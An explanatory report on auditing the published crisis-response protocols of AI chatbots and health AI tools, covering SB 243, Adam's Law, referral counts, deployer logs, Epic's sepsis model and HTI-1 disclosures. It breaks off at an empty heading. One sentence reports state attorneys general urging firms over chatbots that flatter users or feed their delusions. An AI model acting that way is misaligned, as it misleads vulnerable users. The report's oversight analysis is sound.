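# How outside institutions can audit the published safety protocols of AI products in health, education and companionship

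## What a published safety protocol is, and what it takes to check one

A safety protocol is a company's written account of how its AI product detects danger to a user and how the product then responds. Companies publish these protocols for chatbots, tutoring software and medical tools because some users are ill, very young or in distress. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to publish details of their protocol on their websites.

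Each of these products has a developer, which built the underlying AI model, and a deployer, which offers the product to users. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a firm that licenses a model and sells a homework tutor is only a deployer. Hospitals, schools and regulators mostly deal with deployers. These institutions did not build the product and usually cannot inspect how it works, yet they answer to patients and parents when it fails.

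A company's safety protocol may not cover products that other companies build on its model. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm for its assistant Claude describes automated detection in Anthropic's own consumer application. That description does not cover a school product that another company builds on Claude, so the school would have to ask its supplier what detection the product has.

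### From a message to an alert

Suppose a 15-year-old girl is writing to a chatbot at 23:40 on a school night. After complaining about a friend for half an hour, she writes that nobody would mind if she were gone. Real deployers describe the steps that follow, although not every product has all of them.

The first step is detection, for which deployers often use a classifier, which Anthropic describes as a small AI model that scans active conversations. A simple list of keywords would miss the girl's sentence because it contains no alarming word, but here the classifier catches it. Her message becomes the trigger, the event that sets off a safety response.

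The system then has to classify the message it detected. The same sentence could be a line from a short story for English class or a worry about a classmate. Anthropic's detection covers fiction on these themes and users who want to help someone else, and the application offers support resources in those cases too. Another deployer might exclude fiction. A deployer sets out these decisions in a trigger taxonomy, which lists the categories, their definitions, the severity levels and the response tied to each. The girl's message falls in the highest severity level.

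An automatic response follows within seconds. It has two parts, and either can fail while the other works. The chatbot writes a reply, and the application displays a crisis referral, a message that directs the user to a hotline, text line or emergency service. At Anthropic, the reply depends on how the company trained the model, while the referral is a banner with helplines from a partner, ThroughLine.

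OpenAI's *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta* (2025), the Finnish page of the company's announcement of parental controls, describes a small team of trained people who review a teenager's case after the software flags it. Other products' protocols do not include human review of individual conversations. One example is Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), a one-page document for the chatbot Pi.

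The reviewer decides the risk is serious and escalates, which means passing the case to someone who can act: a parent, clinician, school official or emergency service. OpenAI contacts parents by email, text message and phone notification unless they have opted out. When it launched the feature, it was still working out when to call emergency services if no parent responds. The girl's mother gets a text at 00:25, but she is asleep and doesn't read it until 06:30.

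Finally, the system should keep an audit log, a time-stamped record of what it received, decided and did, so that someone else can reconstruct the night's events. Neither Anthropic nor Inflection AI describes such a log in its protocol. Without one, nobody could work out the next morning what "response time" had meant. It was a few seconds to the banner, 25 minutes to the reviewer, 45 minutes to the alert and almost seven hours until a parent knew. A deployer could truthfully advertise any of the first three figures as its response time.

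### Five conditions for an auditable claim

A claim is auditable if an outsider with stated access could test it by a stated procedure and find it false. A claim in a safety protocol must meet five conditions to be auditable.

1. It contains a measurable quantity. Inflection AI promises that Pi will "immediately" acknowledge a user's distress and that the company "regularly" assesses the quality of responses. Two people could argue for ever about whether a given delay was immediate.

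2. It comes with an account of how someone measured the quantity. Pieces, a Texas company whose software summarises patient records for hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one per 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system generates, but the figure means little until one knows what made a hallucination severe and who counted. Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* reports the outcome: Pieces must disclose the definition and the calculation, or else hire an independent auditor. The company denied wrongdoing. Its obligations run for five years, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), a law firm's note to health technology companies.

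3. It applies to a specified product version and period. In December 2025 Anthropic published results for scripted conversations of several turns about suicide and self-harm. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%, so a sentence about "Claude" could have meant either. Anthropic also ran these tests without the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives in the consumer application. The figures therefore describe the model and leave open how the product behaves.

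4. It includes a statement of the evidence that an outsider can obtain, from whom and on what terms.

5. It could turn out false. In OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), which announces alerts to a person whom an adult user has nominated, the company writes that it strives to review these alerts in under one hour. A review that took three hours would not contradict that. Compare Workado, a company that sold a detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the complaint by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, independent testing put the accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%. The claim was bad, but somebody could test it, and the FTC now requires Workado to hold and keep reliable evidence for any such claim.

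*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the definition closest to this list, for AI systems that take actions such as sending email. It requires a policy and its version, the actions and period covered, records that the auditor can get from named writers, and a decision rule that both sides fix before anyone looks at the records. The auditor then returns a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable", and names the missing record if the verdict is "undecidable". Most of the paper's cases concern whether every action obeyed a rule. Safety protocols also contain many rates and times, so they need separate conditions for quantity and method of measurement.

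Any deployer might publish a sentence like "We respond promptly to users at risk." A first revision adds a quantity.

> When our reviewers confirm a serious risk to a user under 18, a text message reaches the linked parent within 60 minutes of the user's message.

The first revision replaces "promptly" with a number of minutes between two events. It still leaves out which version of the product the claim covers, the period in which it has been true, and how the company knows. A second revision adds these details.

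> From 1 July to 30 September 2026, in version 4.2 of the app, 95% of these text messages arrived within 60 minutes. We included all confirmed cases and measured from the time stamp on the user's message to the delivery time the phone company recorded.

What remains is the evidence, and a rule for when the claim fails.

> Any school that licenses the app may appoint an auditor. We send the auditor our time stamps and the phone company sends the delivery times, with names removed. The claim is false if fewer than 95% of confirmed cases met the limit. A case with a missing time stamp counts as late.

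Whoever writes the claim can choose how to treat missing time stamps. Zhao and colleagues would call such a case undecidable, because something missing from the record may still have happened. A stricter rule would count it as a failure. If the claim includes that rule from the start, a deployer gains nothing by losing records.

The final version also covers much less than the original sentence. "Users at risk" has been narrowed to users under 18 with a linked parent whose cases a reviewer confirmed. A child whose message the classifier missed is not counted in the 95% or in the other 5%. In the example that Zhao and colleagues work through, "a person approves every external email" similarly becomes a claim about emails with attachments, in one month, under version 3 of one policy. This narrowing is a drawback of precision, and a reader should ask for a separate claim about each group that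 has dropped out.

Stating what evidence an outsider can obtain is probably the hardest condition for a deployer to meet, because the best evidence is private conversations, many of them with children. Researchers who test AI models for dangerous capabilities face a similar difficulty, because publishing the test could help someone do harm. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a solution for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would attach a claim inventory, which lists every safety claim with its scope, the material needed to check it, and the remaining uncertainty. The scope includes which version of the system the authors tested, in what environment, and with which components switched on.

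Each claim in the inventory also gets a disclosure tier. For a public claim, anyone can rerun the test. For a controlled claim, a confidential panel examines the material and publishes a short statement on whether it supports the claim. If not even a confidential panel can see the material, the claim is restricted, and the authors must "right-scale" it, which means weakening it to what the available evidence supports. In an invented example, a paper includes the claim that 90 days of monitoring showed no escalation of incidents. That claim may stay in the paper as context, but nobody may use it to justify releasing the model.

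A deployer could sort its protocol in the same way. The wording of the crisis referral can be public. Test messages and the results for each severity level might go to a confidential reviewer, since publishing them could show users which messages go undetected. A deployer that won't show real conversations to anyone could still report how many alerts it sent, but it could not conclude from this number that its users are safe.

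The parallel is limited because a conference can reject a paper, while only a customer or regulator can reject a protocol published on a website. Confidential review is also slow. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect each paper to take 40 to 60 hours of panel time and would begin with at most five papers per conference cycle. A school district with dozens of AI products could not spend that long on each, so it would need to share reviews with other districts or reserve them for the riskiest products.

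### Reading, testing and inspecting

An outsider can read the document, test the product from outside, or inspect the deployer's internal records.

Reading a protocol takes little effort and reveals more than one might expect. Inflection AI's page, for example, contains no severity levels, no time limits and no person who receives an alert. Readers need to be careful with terms, though, because the same term can mean different things in different documents. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 safety measures from 13 frameworks and found that terms such as "red teaming", roughly the practice of attacking a system to find its faults, are used for different actions by different people. Reading also cannot establish that a company does anything its protocol describes.

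To check whether a product responds as its protocol promises, someone has to use it. In a seeded test, a tester runs a scripted case through the live product and checks the response. Common Sense Media (2026), a US organisation that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with accounts that represented users aged 13 to 17, on the app and the website, with free and paid accounts, and with memory and web search on and off. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude displayed crisis resources, and it maintained its response when they pushed back or changed the subject. This is good evidence that the automatic response exists. A tester who also controls a linked parent account could time how long the alert takes to arrive.

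Scripted cases may differ from what real users write, however, so the pass rate on them is not the detection rate among real users. Testers also cannot see how reviewers handle real cases on a busy night. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which is about the companies that build the most capable models, reaches a similar conclusion about short audits that rely on outside testing and a few company documents. Such audits can reveal basic failures of a safeguard, but not deliberate concealment or a gap between the documents and daily practice.

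Internal records are the only source on real cases, including how long reviewers took, how often they overruled the classifier and which version was running. Their weakness is that the deployer writes them. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a deployer keeps its own log and can leave entries out, no sound rule that uses only the log can return "supported". For any log that looks perfect, there is a possible history in which one more case occurred, went wrong and was never entered, and the log would be identical with or without that case. Digital signatures do not help, because they protect only the entries that exist. A claim about every case is easier to refute, because one authenticated failure is enough, provided that any record in which a missing entry counts as evidence is complete.

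A log of flagged cases can also be incomplete even when everyone is honest. If the classifier had missed the girl's message, no one would have reviewed or logged it, and the records for that night would have shown no problem. To find such cases, an auditor would have to sample unflagged conversations, which is far more intrusive.

Outside testing can supply part of what the log lacks. A tester who sends forty scripted messages on known dates has a record independent of the deployer. An auditor can then ask for the log and check whether it includes all forty with the right times. This works only if the deployer cannot tell the test accounts from real ones.

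### Following the protocol, and whether the protocol works

In the invented example, the deployer did everything it had promised. The classifier flagged the message, the banner appeared, a reviewer read the case, and the alert arrived within the hour, but the mother didn't learn of it until 06:30. A phone call that rang until somebody answered might have worked better. An auditor could confirm that the deployer follows its protocol and still doubt that the protocol protects a 15-year-old at midnight.

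*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which examine whether a company does what its framework requires, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework is good enough. The paper focuses on developers and catastrophic risks such as large cyberattacks, but the same distinction applies to deployers.

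In Common Sense Media's assessment of Claude, for example, crisis resources appeared as Anthropic had promised. Common Sense Media still concluded that Claude is not safe or reliable for teenagers who want mental health advice or emotional support because, it said, a general assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer. This does not mean that Anthropic broke its protocol, since the company requires users to be 18 or older and warns in the same document that the service may not suit minors.

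When a deployer licenses its model, whether its protocol works also depends on the company that trained the model and may update it, because the model produces the chatbot's replies. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a deployer would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

The two questions need different evidence. Time stamps and case files can settle most disputes about compliance. To judge whether a protocol works, an auditor has to know how many real cases the system missed, how many alerts were false, and what happened to the people afterwards, which the deployer itself may never learn. OpenAI concedes that it will sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, and considers this better than staying silent. That may well be right, but it depends on facts that even a complete log of on-time alerts would not include, such as how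 many false alarms there are for each real one and whether a teenager whose parents receive a false alarm goes on confiding in anyone.

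## What companion chatbots publish about users in crisis

Companion chatbots are AI systems that people talk to for company. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, covers any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Replika and Character.AI fit this definition. General assistants probably do too, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill, counts ChatGPT and Gemini among the products that can be companions. SB 243 excludes customer service bots, smart speakers and video game characters that can talk only about the game.

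### What SB 243 requires

Under the act, a deployer (an "operator") may not let its chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral for users who express thoughts of either, and the operator must publish "details on the protocol" on its website. The act does not define "details", so a hotline number and a sentence about filters might be enough.

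Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", or thoughts of suicide. The Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the act offers no guidance on which methods are suitable.

From 1 July 2027, each operator must send a yearly report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The only number in the report is the count of crisis referrals the operator issued in the preceding calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. The report must also describe how the operator detects and responds to suicidal thoughts, and how it stops the chatbot from discussing suicide with the user. It must not contain personal information. Because the report may include "only the information listed" in the act, an operator that wanted to add its number of users would have to publish it elsewhere.

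The state health department, CDPH, expects the reports to help it understand "the scope and nuances of suicide-related issues" on these platforms. They may be too limited for that, since each contains only one number and some prose.

The California Legislature's staff analysis *SB 243* describes an earlier draft of the bill that would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up the subject. By September 2025 legislators had replaced both figures with the count of referrals, according to a later analysis, *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025). They had also dropped a requirement for outside audits. Of the two figures, the count of times the chatbot raised the subject is probably the greater loss, because it would have measured something the product did wrong, whereas referrals mostly reflect what users write.

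### Why a referral count is hard to interpret

Suppose a chatbot held a million conversations last year, and in 1,000 of them the user was in real danger. Its classifier flagged 500 of those and 500 harmless conversations, so the operator reported 1,000 referrals. This year the operator reports 1,400. Any of four changes could explain the rise.

| What changed | Real cases | Caught | False flags | Referrals reported | Missed |
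| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (last year) | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 40% more users | 1,400 | 700 | 700 | 1,400 | 700 |
| More distress among the same users | 1,800 | 900 | 500 | 1,400 | 900 |
| Better detection | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 1,400 | 100 |
| More false flags | 1,000 | 500 | 900 | 1,400 | 500 |

The Office of Suicide Prevention would receive the same figure in all four scenarios, although the number of missed cases ranges from 100 to 900. From that figure, the office could not tell whether an operator had nearly doubled its sensitivity or its classifier had started flagging song lyrics.

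The count also depends on what an operator treats as one referral. A thirty-message conversation could add thirty to the total if a banner reappears with every message, but only one if it appears once per conversation. Anthropic's banner also appears for fiction, so its count would include people writing fiction. At OpenAI, the referral can be part of the chatbot's reply. *Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI published in August 2025, describes the logic as "built into model behavior". SB 243 refers to a "notification", and it is unclear whether a sentence in a reply is one. The act also does not specify whether users outside California count.

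Comparing referral counts between operators is even less useful for judging which product is safer. More than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, according to OpenAI data reported in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. If each of them received one referral a week, the yearly count would exceed 50 million, while a small service might report a dozen.

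An auditor could compare the published count with the operator's own log, and a count of zero from a large service would be a good reason to investigate. But an auditor needs a rate to learn whether a protocol works. ABC7 News also reported OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help such as helplines 9% of the time. That figure is more useful than a count if the reader knows whether it comes from real conversations or from tests. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission that advises Virginia's legislature, suggests that operators report the conditions under which they made referrals and the chatbot's inappropriate responses to people in crisis. Operators would still have to find those responses, and those that searched most thoroughly would report the most.

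### What Adam's Law adds in July 2027

On 10 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law. It keeps SB 243's duties to maintain and publish a protocol, and from 1 July 2027 it adds several more for operators that admit users under 18. The text is available from GovBuddy, a legislation-tracking service (*SB 1119*, 2026).

Before such an operator releases a new companion chatbot, or an update that materially changes an existing one, it must assess the risks to children in writing. The assessment covers physical, financial and severe psychological harm, invasion of privacy and discrimination. It must summarise the operator's evaluation results, describe its methods and cite the public benchmarks (shared sets of test cases) consulted. An operator that relied solely on public benchmarks must justify doing so. A serious evaluation would probably produce detection rates,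 but the operator doesn't have to publish the assessment.

The public instead gets a child safety policy. It gives a "high-level description" of the age checks, default settings and crisis protocol, and of how the operator designed the chatbot to prevent harm and respond when it detects harm. The operator must keep the policy accurate, which has some value, but a general enough statement is accurate however well the product works. For example, "We use automated systems to detect distress" is true whether a classifier catches 95% of cases or 5%.

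The operator must back the policy with a documented crisis response protocol that includes timely support inside the product and a clear referral to a crisis service. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a streamlined way to reach a crisis line, or do both. An operator that gives the child this access to a crisis line does not have to notify the parent at that point.

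The final text requires operators that alert parents to do so "as soon as practicable", unless the alert would itself put the child at risk of serious harm. The version before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2026 set a limit of 12 hours, which an auditor could have compared with time stamps. The final text has no specific time limit. The July version would also have let outsiders read incident reports that other people had filed with the operator. Under the final text, outsiders can file reports but have no right to read anyone else's.

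Adults-only services are largely exempt. An operator that bars children must check users' ages and publish a high-level description of how it does so, but it does not need a child safety policy. SB 243 will remain the main reason for the operators of Claude and Pi, which admit only adults, to publish anything about crises.

Other states have similar laws. New York's came first, in 2025, and requires reasonable efforts to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts. The law firm Davis Polk notes that California's act went further by adding reporting requirements. JCOTS lists Connecticut, Oregon and Washington among the states that modelled their measures on SB 243. It also warns that terms like "reasonable efforts" will stay vague where no agency has the technical expertise and authority to clarify them.

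### What seven services publish

Replika's undated help article on crises is the shortest of the seven pages, at four sentences. It advises a user in immediate danger to "exit the app and call emergency services". The article does not describe what the app does when somebody types that they want to die, so a tester has nothing to compare the app's behaviour with.

CHAI's *Safety Center*, also undated but online in November 2026, includes a protocol of two short paragraphs. It says that "every user message is scanned in real time", but even a very poor classifier can scan every message, so this doesn't show how reliably the system detects risk. The protocol has two triggers. If the system detects "self-harm content", it refuses to reply or substitutes a safer reply, whereas a user who expresses "self-harm intent" gets a crisis referral. CHAI defines neither term, so a tester who saw a substituted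 reply and no referral could not tell whether the system had failed.

MatchWell's *Safety Protocols* (2025) covers a service that calls its chatbots digital twins. It is little more than a summary of SB 243 and a promise to file referral counts from July 2027. It is the only one of the seven pages with a version label (v2025-12-28), but the label is for the document, and none of the pages states which version of the software it describes.

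Daydream, a young companion service, has published the most testable account. According to its *Safety* (2026), last updated on 9 June, the system checks every message in a one-to-one chat before the companion replies. It combines pattern matching, a language model that examines worrying messages in context, and a signal for whether risk is building over the session. For comparison, when Character.AI announced new safeguards in October 2024, TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* described a pop-up triggered by keywords.

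When Daydream's system detects a crisis, the companion stops replying and a full-screen panel of helplines appears. If the user closes the panel, the system assesses the next message "again from scratch". A tester with an ordinary account could check this in ten minutes. The test would not show whether a companion's silence is good for someone in distress, and Daydream offers no evidence on that question.

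Daydream promises to treat a message as a possible crisis if a check fails or times out. An outside tester cannot make the check time out on demand, so only internal records could confirm this. The rule is cautious and probably good, but an hour of server trouble could add hundreds of referrals to Daydream's yearly count without any change in its users.

OpenAI divides its account of ChatGPT among several pages. *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* covers the local helplines that the product displays, and *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* covers alerts to parents. According to the second page as of late November 2026, parents may receive an alert when trained reviewers identify a "serious" self-harm concern or signs of disordered eating, or when OpenAI permanently closes a teenager's account over violence. OpenAI warns that alerts are "not real-time monitoring" and "may not identify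 every concern". Any detector misses some cases, so the warning would be more helpful with an estimate of how many this one misses.

The same page does state some limits that a parent can act on. Alerts about disordered eating cover only ordinary chats, not ChatGPT's work and coding modes. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, which ends the alerts, although the parent receives a notice. The page gives its date as "Updated: 3 days ago", so someone reading a saved copy can't tell from that alone when the page was updated.

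The protocols for Claude and Pi are more formal but contain no more figures. Anthropic writes that its detection systems are "regularly evaluated and updated", and links to a separate post about its evaluations. It also mentions internal procedures for concerns raised in user reports, but doesn't describe them. Anthropic's protocol is undated but was online by February 2026. Inflection AI runs "custom safety benchmarks" on its models but gives no results.

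| Page | Trigger definitions | Detection rate | Latency | Blind spots | Logs | Date on the page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, parental controls | Partly: kinds of concern, with "serious" undefined | No | No | Partly: modes that some alerts exclude | No | Relative only |
| Anthropic, Claude | Partly: includes fiction and worry about others | No | No | No | No | None |
| Inflection AI, Pi | No | No | No: "immediately" | No | No | 22 December 2025 |
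| CHAI | No: two undefined terms | No | No: "in real time" | No | No | None |
| Replika | No | No | No | No | No | None |
| Daydream | Partly: includes failed checks | No | No: "before any reply" | No: only "not perfect" | No | 9 June 2026 |
| MatchWell | No | No | No | No | No | 28 December 2025 |

A "no" applies only to the page in that row. Some companies publish more elsewhere, as Anthropic did with its test results and OpenAI with its one-hour target for reviewing alerts about adults. A hospital or school that relied on the seven pages alone would find no detection rates or response times. It could still check whether the banner or panel appears and whether the chatbot continues the conversation.

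### The case for general descriptions

One reason to keep published protocols general is that users might use the details to evade detection. A teenager who doesn't want her mother to receive an alert could avoid the trigger phrases on a published list. This justifies keeping phrases, test messages and thresholds confidential, but not withholding detection rates or response times, which wouldn't help anyone word a message to avoid detection.

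The case for publishing definitions of what triggers a crisis response is less clear-cut, but companies already publish detailed definitions for other purposes. JanitorAI's *Suicide And Self-harm*, dated "02/04/2026" (February or April), sets out content rules for a platform of chatbot characters. The rules allow a character with a history of self-harm in a serious story but prohibit any portrayal that encourages it, including through coded language or jokes. These rules cover what people may write, not what triggers a crisis response, but publishing the triggers in similar detail would reveal little more. Whether to disclose a classifier's blind spots is a harder question. If an operator disclosed that its classifier performs badly in Portuguese, the information would be useful to parents, but a Portuguese-speaking teenager could also use it to avoid detection.

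Privacy is a strong argument against publishing conversations. OpenAI includes no chat details even in the "intentionally limited" alert it sends to an adult's chosen contact. Operators can publish a detection rate without revealing what any user wrote, although a very small service might have to publish ranges, because a breakdown by age and month could identify one person. The main privacy risk comes from measuring the rate, because somebody has to read unflagged conversations unless the operator relies on scripted tests.

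Cost matters most to small firms. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told California legislators that yearly risk assessments and independent audits would burden startups disproportionately. Adam's Law now exempts operators with revenue below $500 million from its audits until 2032. Estimating a detection rate is expensive, and a service with few users may not see enough real cases in a year to estimate one at all. Publishing definitions, dates and known limits costs much less. Daydream describes itself as "early and evolving" but published more detail that outsiders can check than CHAI or Replika did.

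Sharing the work could also make detection rates easier to produce. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a think tank that favours self-regulation, proposes that industry coalitions develop baseline standards, including escalation protocols for self-harm. If an independent body also held a common set of confidential test cases, a small operator could get a detection rate without building its own evaluation.

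Companies also fear lawsuits. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that forcing companies to publish internal analyses "could chill candor and invite litigation". SB 243 lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A company that publishes a sensitivity of 85% gives plaintiffs' lawyers evidence that its system misses 15% of the cases it should detect, which a description of its "multi-layered approach" would not. Employees who expect their risk assessment to be published may also write a blander one. These are fair reasons to keep the full assessment confidential. They are weaker objections to a short list of figures that every operator must publish in the same form, because then no company stands out for admitting errors.

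In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states sent a letter urging OpenAI, Anthropic, Chai AI, Replika and other companies to publish timelines for detection and response, with 24 hours as an example for high-risk outputs, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The request concerned chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions, but a company could just as easily publish a time limit for responding to suicidal users.

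TechNet, a technology trade association, objected to Adam's Law partly because, as it correctly pointed out, nobody could yet tell whether SB 243 was working. The first reports were not due until July 2027. The referral counts in those reports will not settle the question, so legislators who want evidence would have to require something else, such as each product's results on a common set of test cases.

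## What health AI products disclose to hospitals and regulators

Some health AI products run inside a hospital's record system and warn staff that a patient may be deteriorating. Others are chatbots that talk to people about their mental health, and their users face many of the same crises as users of companion chatbots. Suppliers of health products often disclose more than companion services do, but much of this information goes to the hospital that buys the product or to a government agency, and patients rarely see it.

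### A test of Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, a large supplier of electronic records to American hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, although outsiders had published little about how well it worked.

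Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with the recorded outcomes of 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), and 843 of those involved sepsis. It therefore caught 33% of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

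Epic had described the model's accuracy with a different measure, the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5. Epic's documents gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, as it expects hospitals to do before using it. That is a reasonable objection to the threshold they used, but a different threshold would not change the 0.63.

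The researchers could count missed cases because doctors usually diagnose and record sepsis eventually, whether or not the software flagged it. A chatbot company has no equivalent record of users who were in danger but went undetected. A hospital with its own patient data is therefore much better placed to conduct an audit than a school or a parent.

In 2022 Epic released a redesigned model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. Hospitals that do so get different versions, so one hospital's results are a poor guide to another's. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues at Michigan (2024) found a further problem with the original model. It scored 0.87 on the same measure when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and 0.53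 for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model had probably been picking up signs that doctors already suspected an infection. A detection rate for such a tool is of little use unless the supplier also states how early the detections came.

### The 31 source attributes

Since January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 has required suppliers of certified health record software to disclose much more about their predictive tools. The rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme. ONC's guide to the requirement, *Decision support interventions* (2024), covers any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A sepsis alert is a typical example.

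For each tool, the supplier must provide 31 facts, called source attributes. They include who developed and funded the tool, which patients and users it is for, when it is unsuitable, and its known risks and limitations. Others describe the training data, the tool's accuracy and fairness, and how the supplier monitors and updates it.

ONC allows a supplier to mark 11 of the 31 items as unavailable. These include most of what a sceptical hospital would want to know: who tested the tool on outside data and how they did it, how well it performed on that data and on the hospital's own, whether it improved patients' outcomes, and how often the supplier updates it. The only performance results the supplier must give are for test data from the same source as the training data. Epic's results in Michigan suggest how much such figures could overstate a model's performance.

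The 31 attributes also don't include a version number or release date. The rule does require release and revision dates for conventional alerts based on published research or guidelines, so the omission for predictive tools is odd. A supplier has to keep the descriptions up to date, but a hospital could not tell from the attributes alone which version of a tool produced the performance figures.

The hospital selects the readers, who are "a limited set of identified users." Patients and outside researchers have no right of access, although suppliers must publish a summary of how they manage the tools' risks. The rule also leaves out many tools that hospitals add themselves. If a hospital buys a sepsis alert separately from another company, the record supplier does not have to fill in the alert's attributes, even when it appears on the same screen as the supplier's own alerts.

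### The repeal of the federal requirement

ONC has decided to abolish the source attributes for predictive tools and the duty to manage those tools' risks. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reports in its review *Department of Health and Human Services* that the new rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. The old requirements remain in force until then.

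The December 2025 proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule removes only 14. ONC therefore dropped many of its proposed changes but kept this one.

ONC gave several reasons, which Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises. It said that clinicians rarely opened the descriptions while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA, which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. In the proposal, ONC had also argued that no public evidence showed the descriptions had benefited patients, for example by leading a hospital to withdraw a deficient algorithm.

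The American Hospital Association (2026), which has nearly 5,000 member organisations, asked ONC to keep the requirement. Its members had described it as one of the few transparency standards that helped them choose and introduce AI tools. According to Nonalgorithmic, California's attorney general and a large majority of those who commented on the subject also opposed removing it. Some commenters pointed out that hospital purchasing and safety teams are the ones who use the descriptions, so it matters little if a doctor ignores them.

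The objectors have the better argument. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to abolish it, which is little time to gather evidence about patients. Cost is a stronger reason to abolish it, but the estimated saving of $1.55 billion reported in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) is for the whole rule, and the source attributes account for only part of it. The FDA also does not review many of the decision tools inside health records.

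*The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that, before ONC made its decision, critics warned the change would end the only federal transparency mandate for AI in certified records. More than 96% of American hospitals use such records. A hospital can still demand the same 31 facts in its contract, and a large one will probably get them. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have no one to review them.

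### FDA summaries and a voluntary model card

The FDA publishes a list of more than a thousand AI-enabled devices it has authorised, and anyone can read a summary of most of them online. Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company writes the summary, which covers the device's intended use, its similarity to the older device and the tests supporting the application.

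The summaries published for FDA-reviewed AI devices vary greatly in how much they reveal. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) examined about a thousand devices and found that more than half of the summaries included no performance metric, such as sensitivity. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA encouraged companies to add a model card, a short standard description of the model and its limits.

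The FDA publishes a fuller account, called a decision summary, when it authorises a new type of device. In April 2024 it authorised one such device, Sepsis ImmunoScore, a sepsis tool from the company Prenosis. Epic had released its original sepsis model without FDA review, so the public had no comparable document about a tool that was already in hundreds of hospitals.

An FDA summary describes the device as it was when authorised. Companies may make minor changes without a new application, and some have the FDA's advance approval for planned updates. A hospital that reads a summary from 2023 should therefore ask the supplier what has changed since.

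The Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit association of hospitals, technology companies and other organisations, offers a model card for tools with or without FDA authorisation. (It is unrelated to CHAI, the companion chatbot service.) The coalition designed the card partly to help developers comply with HTI-1, and its contents overlap with the rule's source attributes. A developer describes the intended use, target patients, known risks and biases, training data and maintenance plan, and reports results under headings for usefulness, fairness and safety. The card also has fields for the version and release date, which the source attributes lack.

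The developer fills in the card and chooses the metrics, so a completed card can include a flattering measure and omit the number of false alarms. A buyer who compares two cards may notice the omission. With HTI-1's requirement gone, the main pressure on developers to complete a card will come from hospitals that refuse to buy a product without one.

### England's safety case and hazard log

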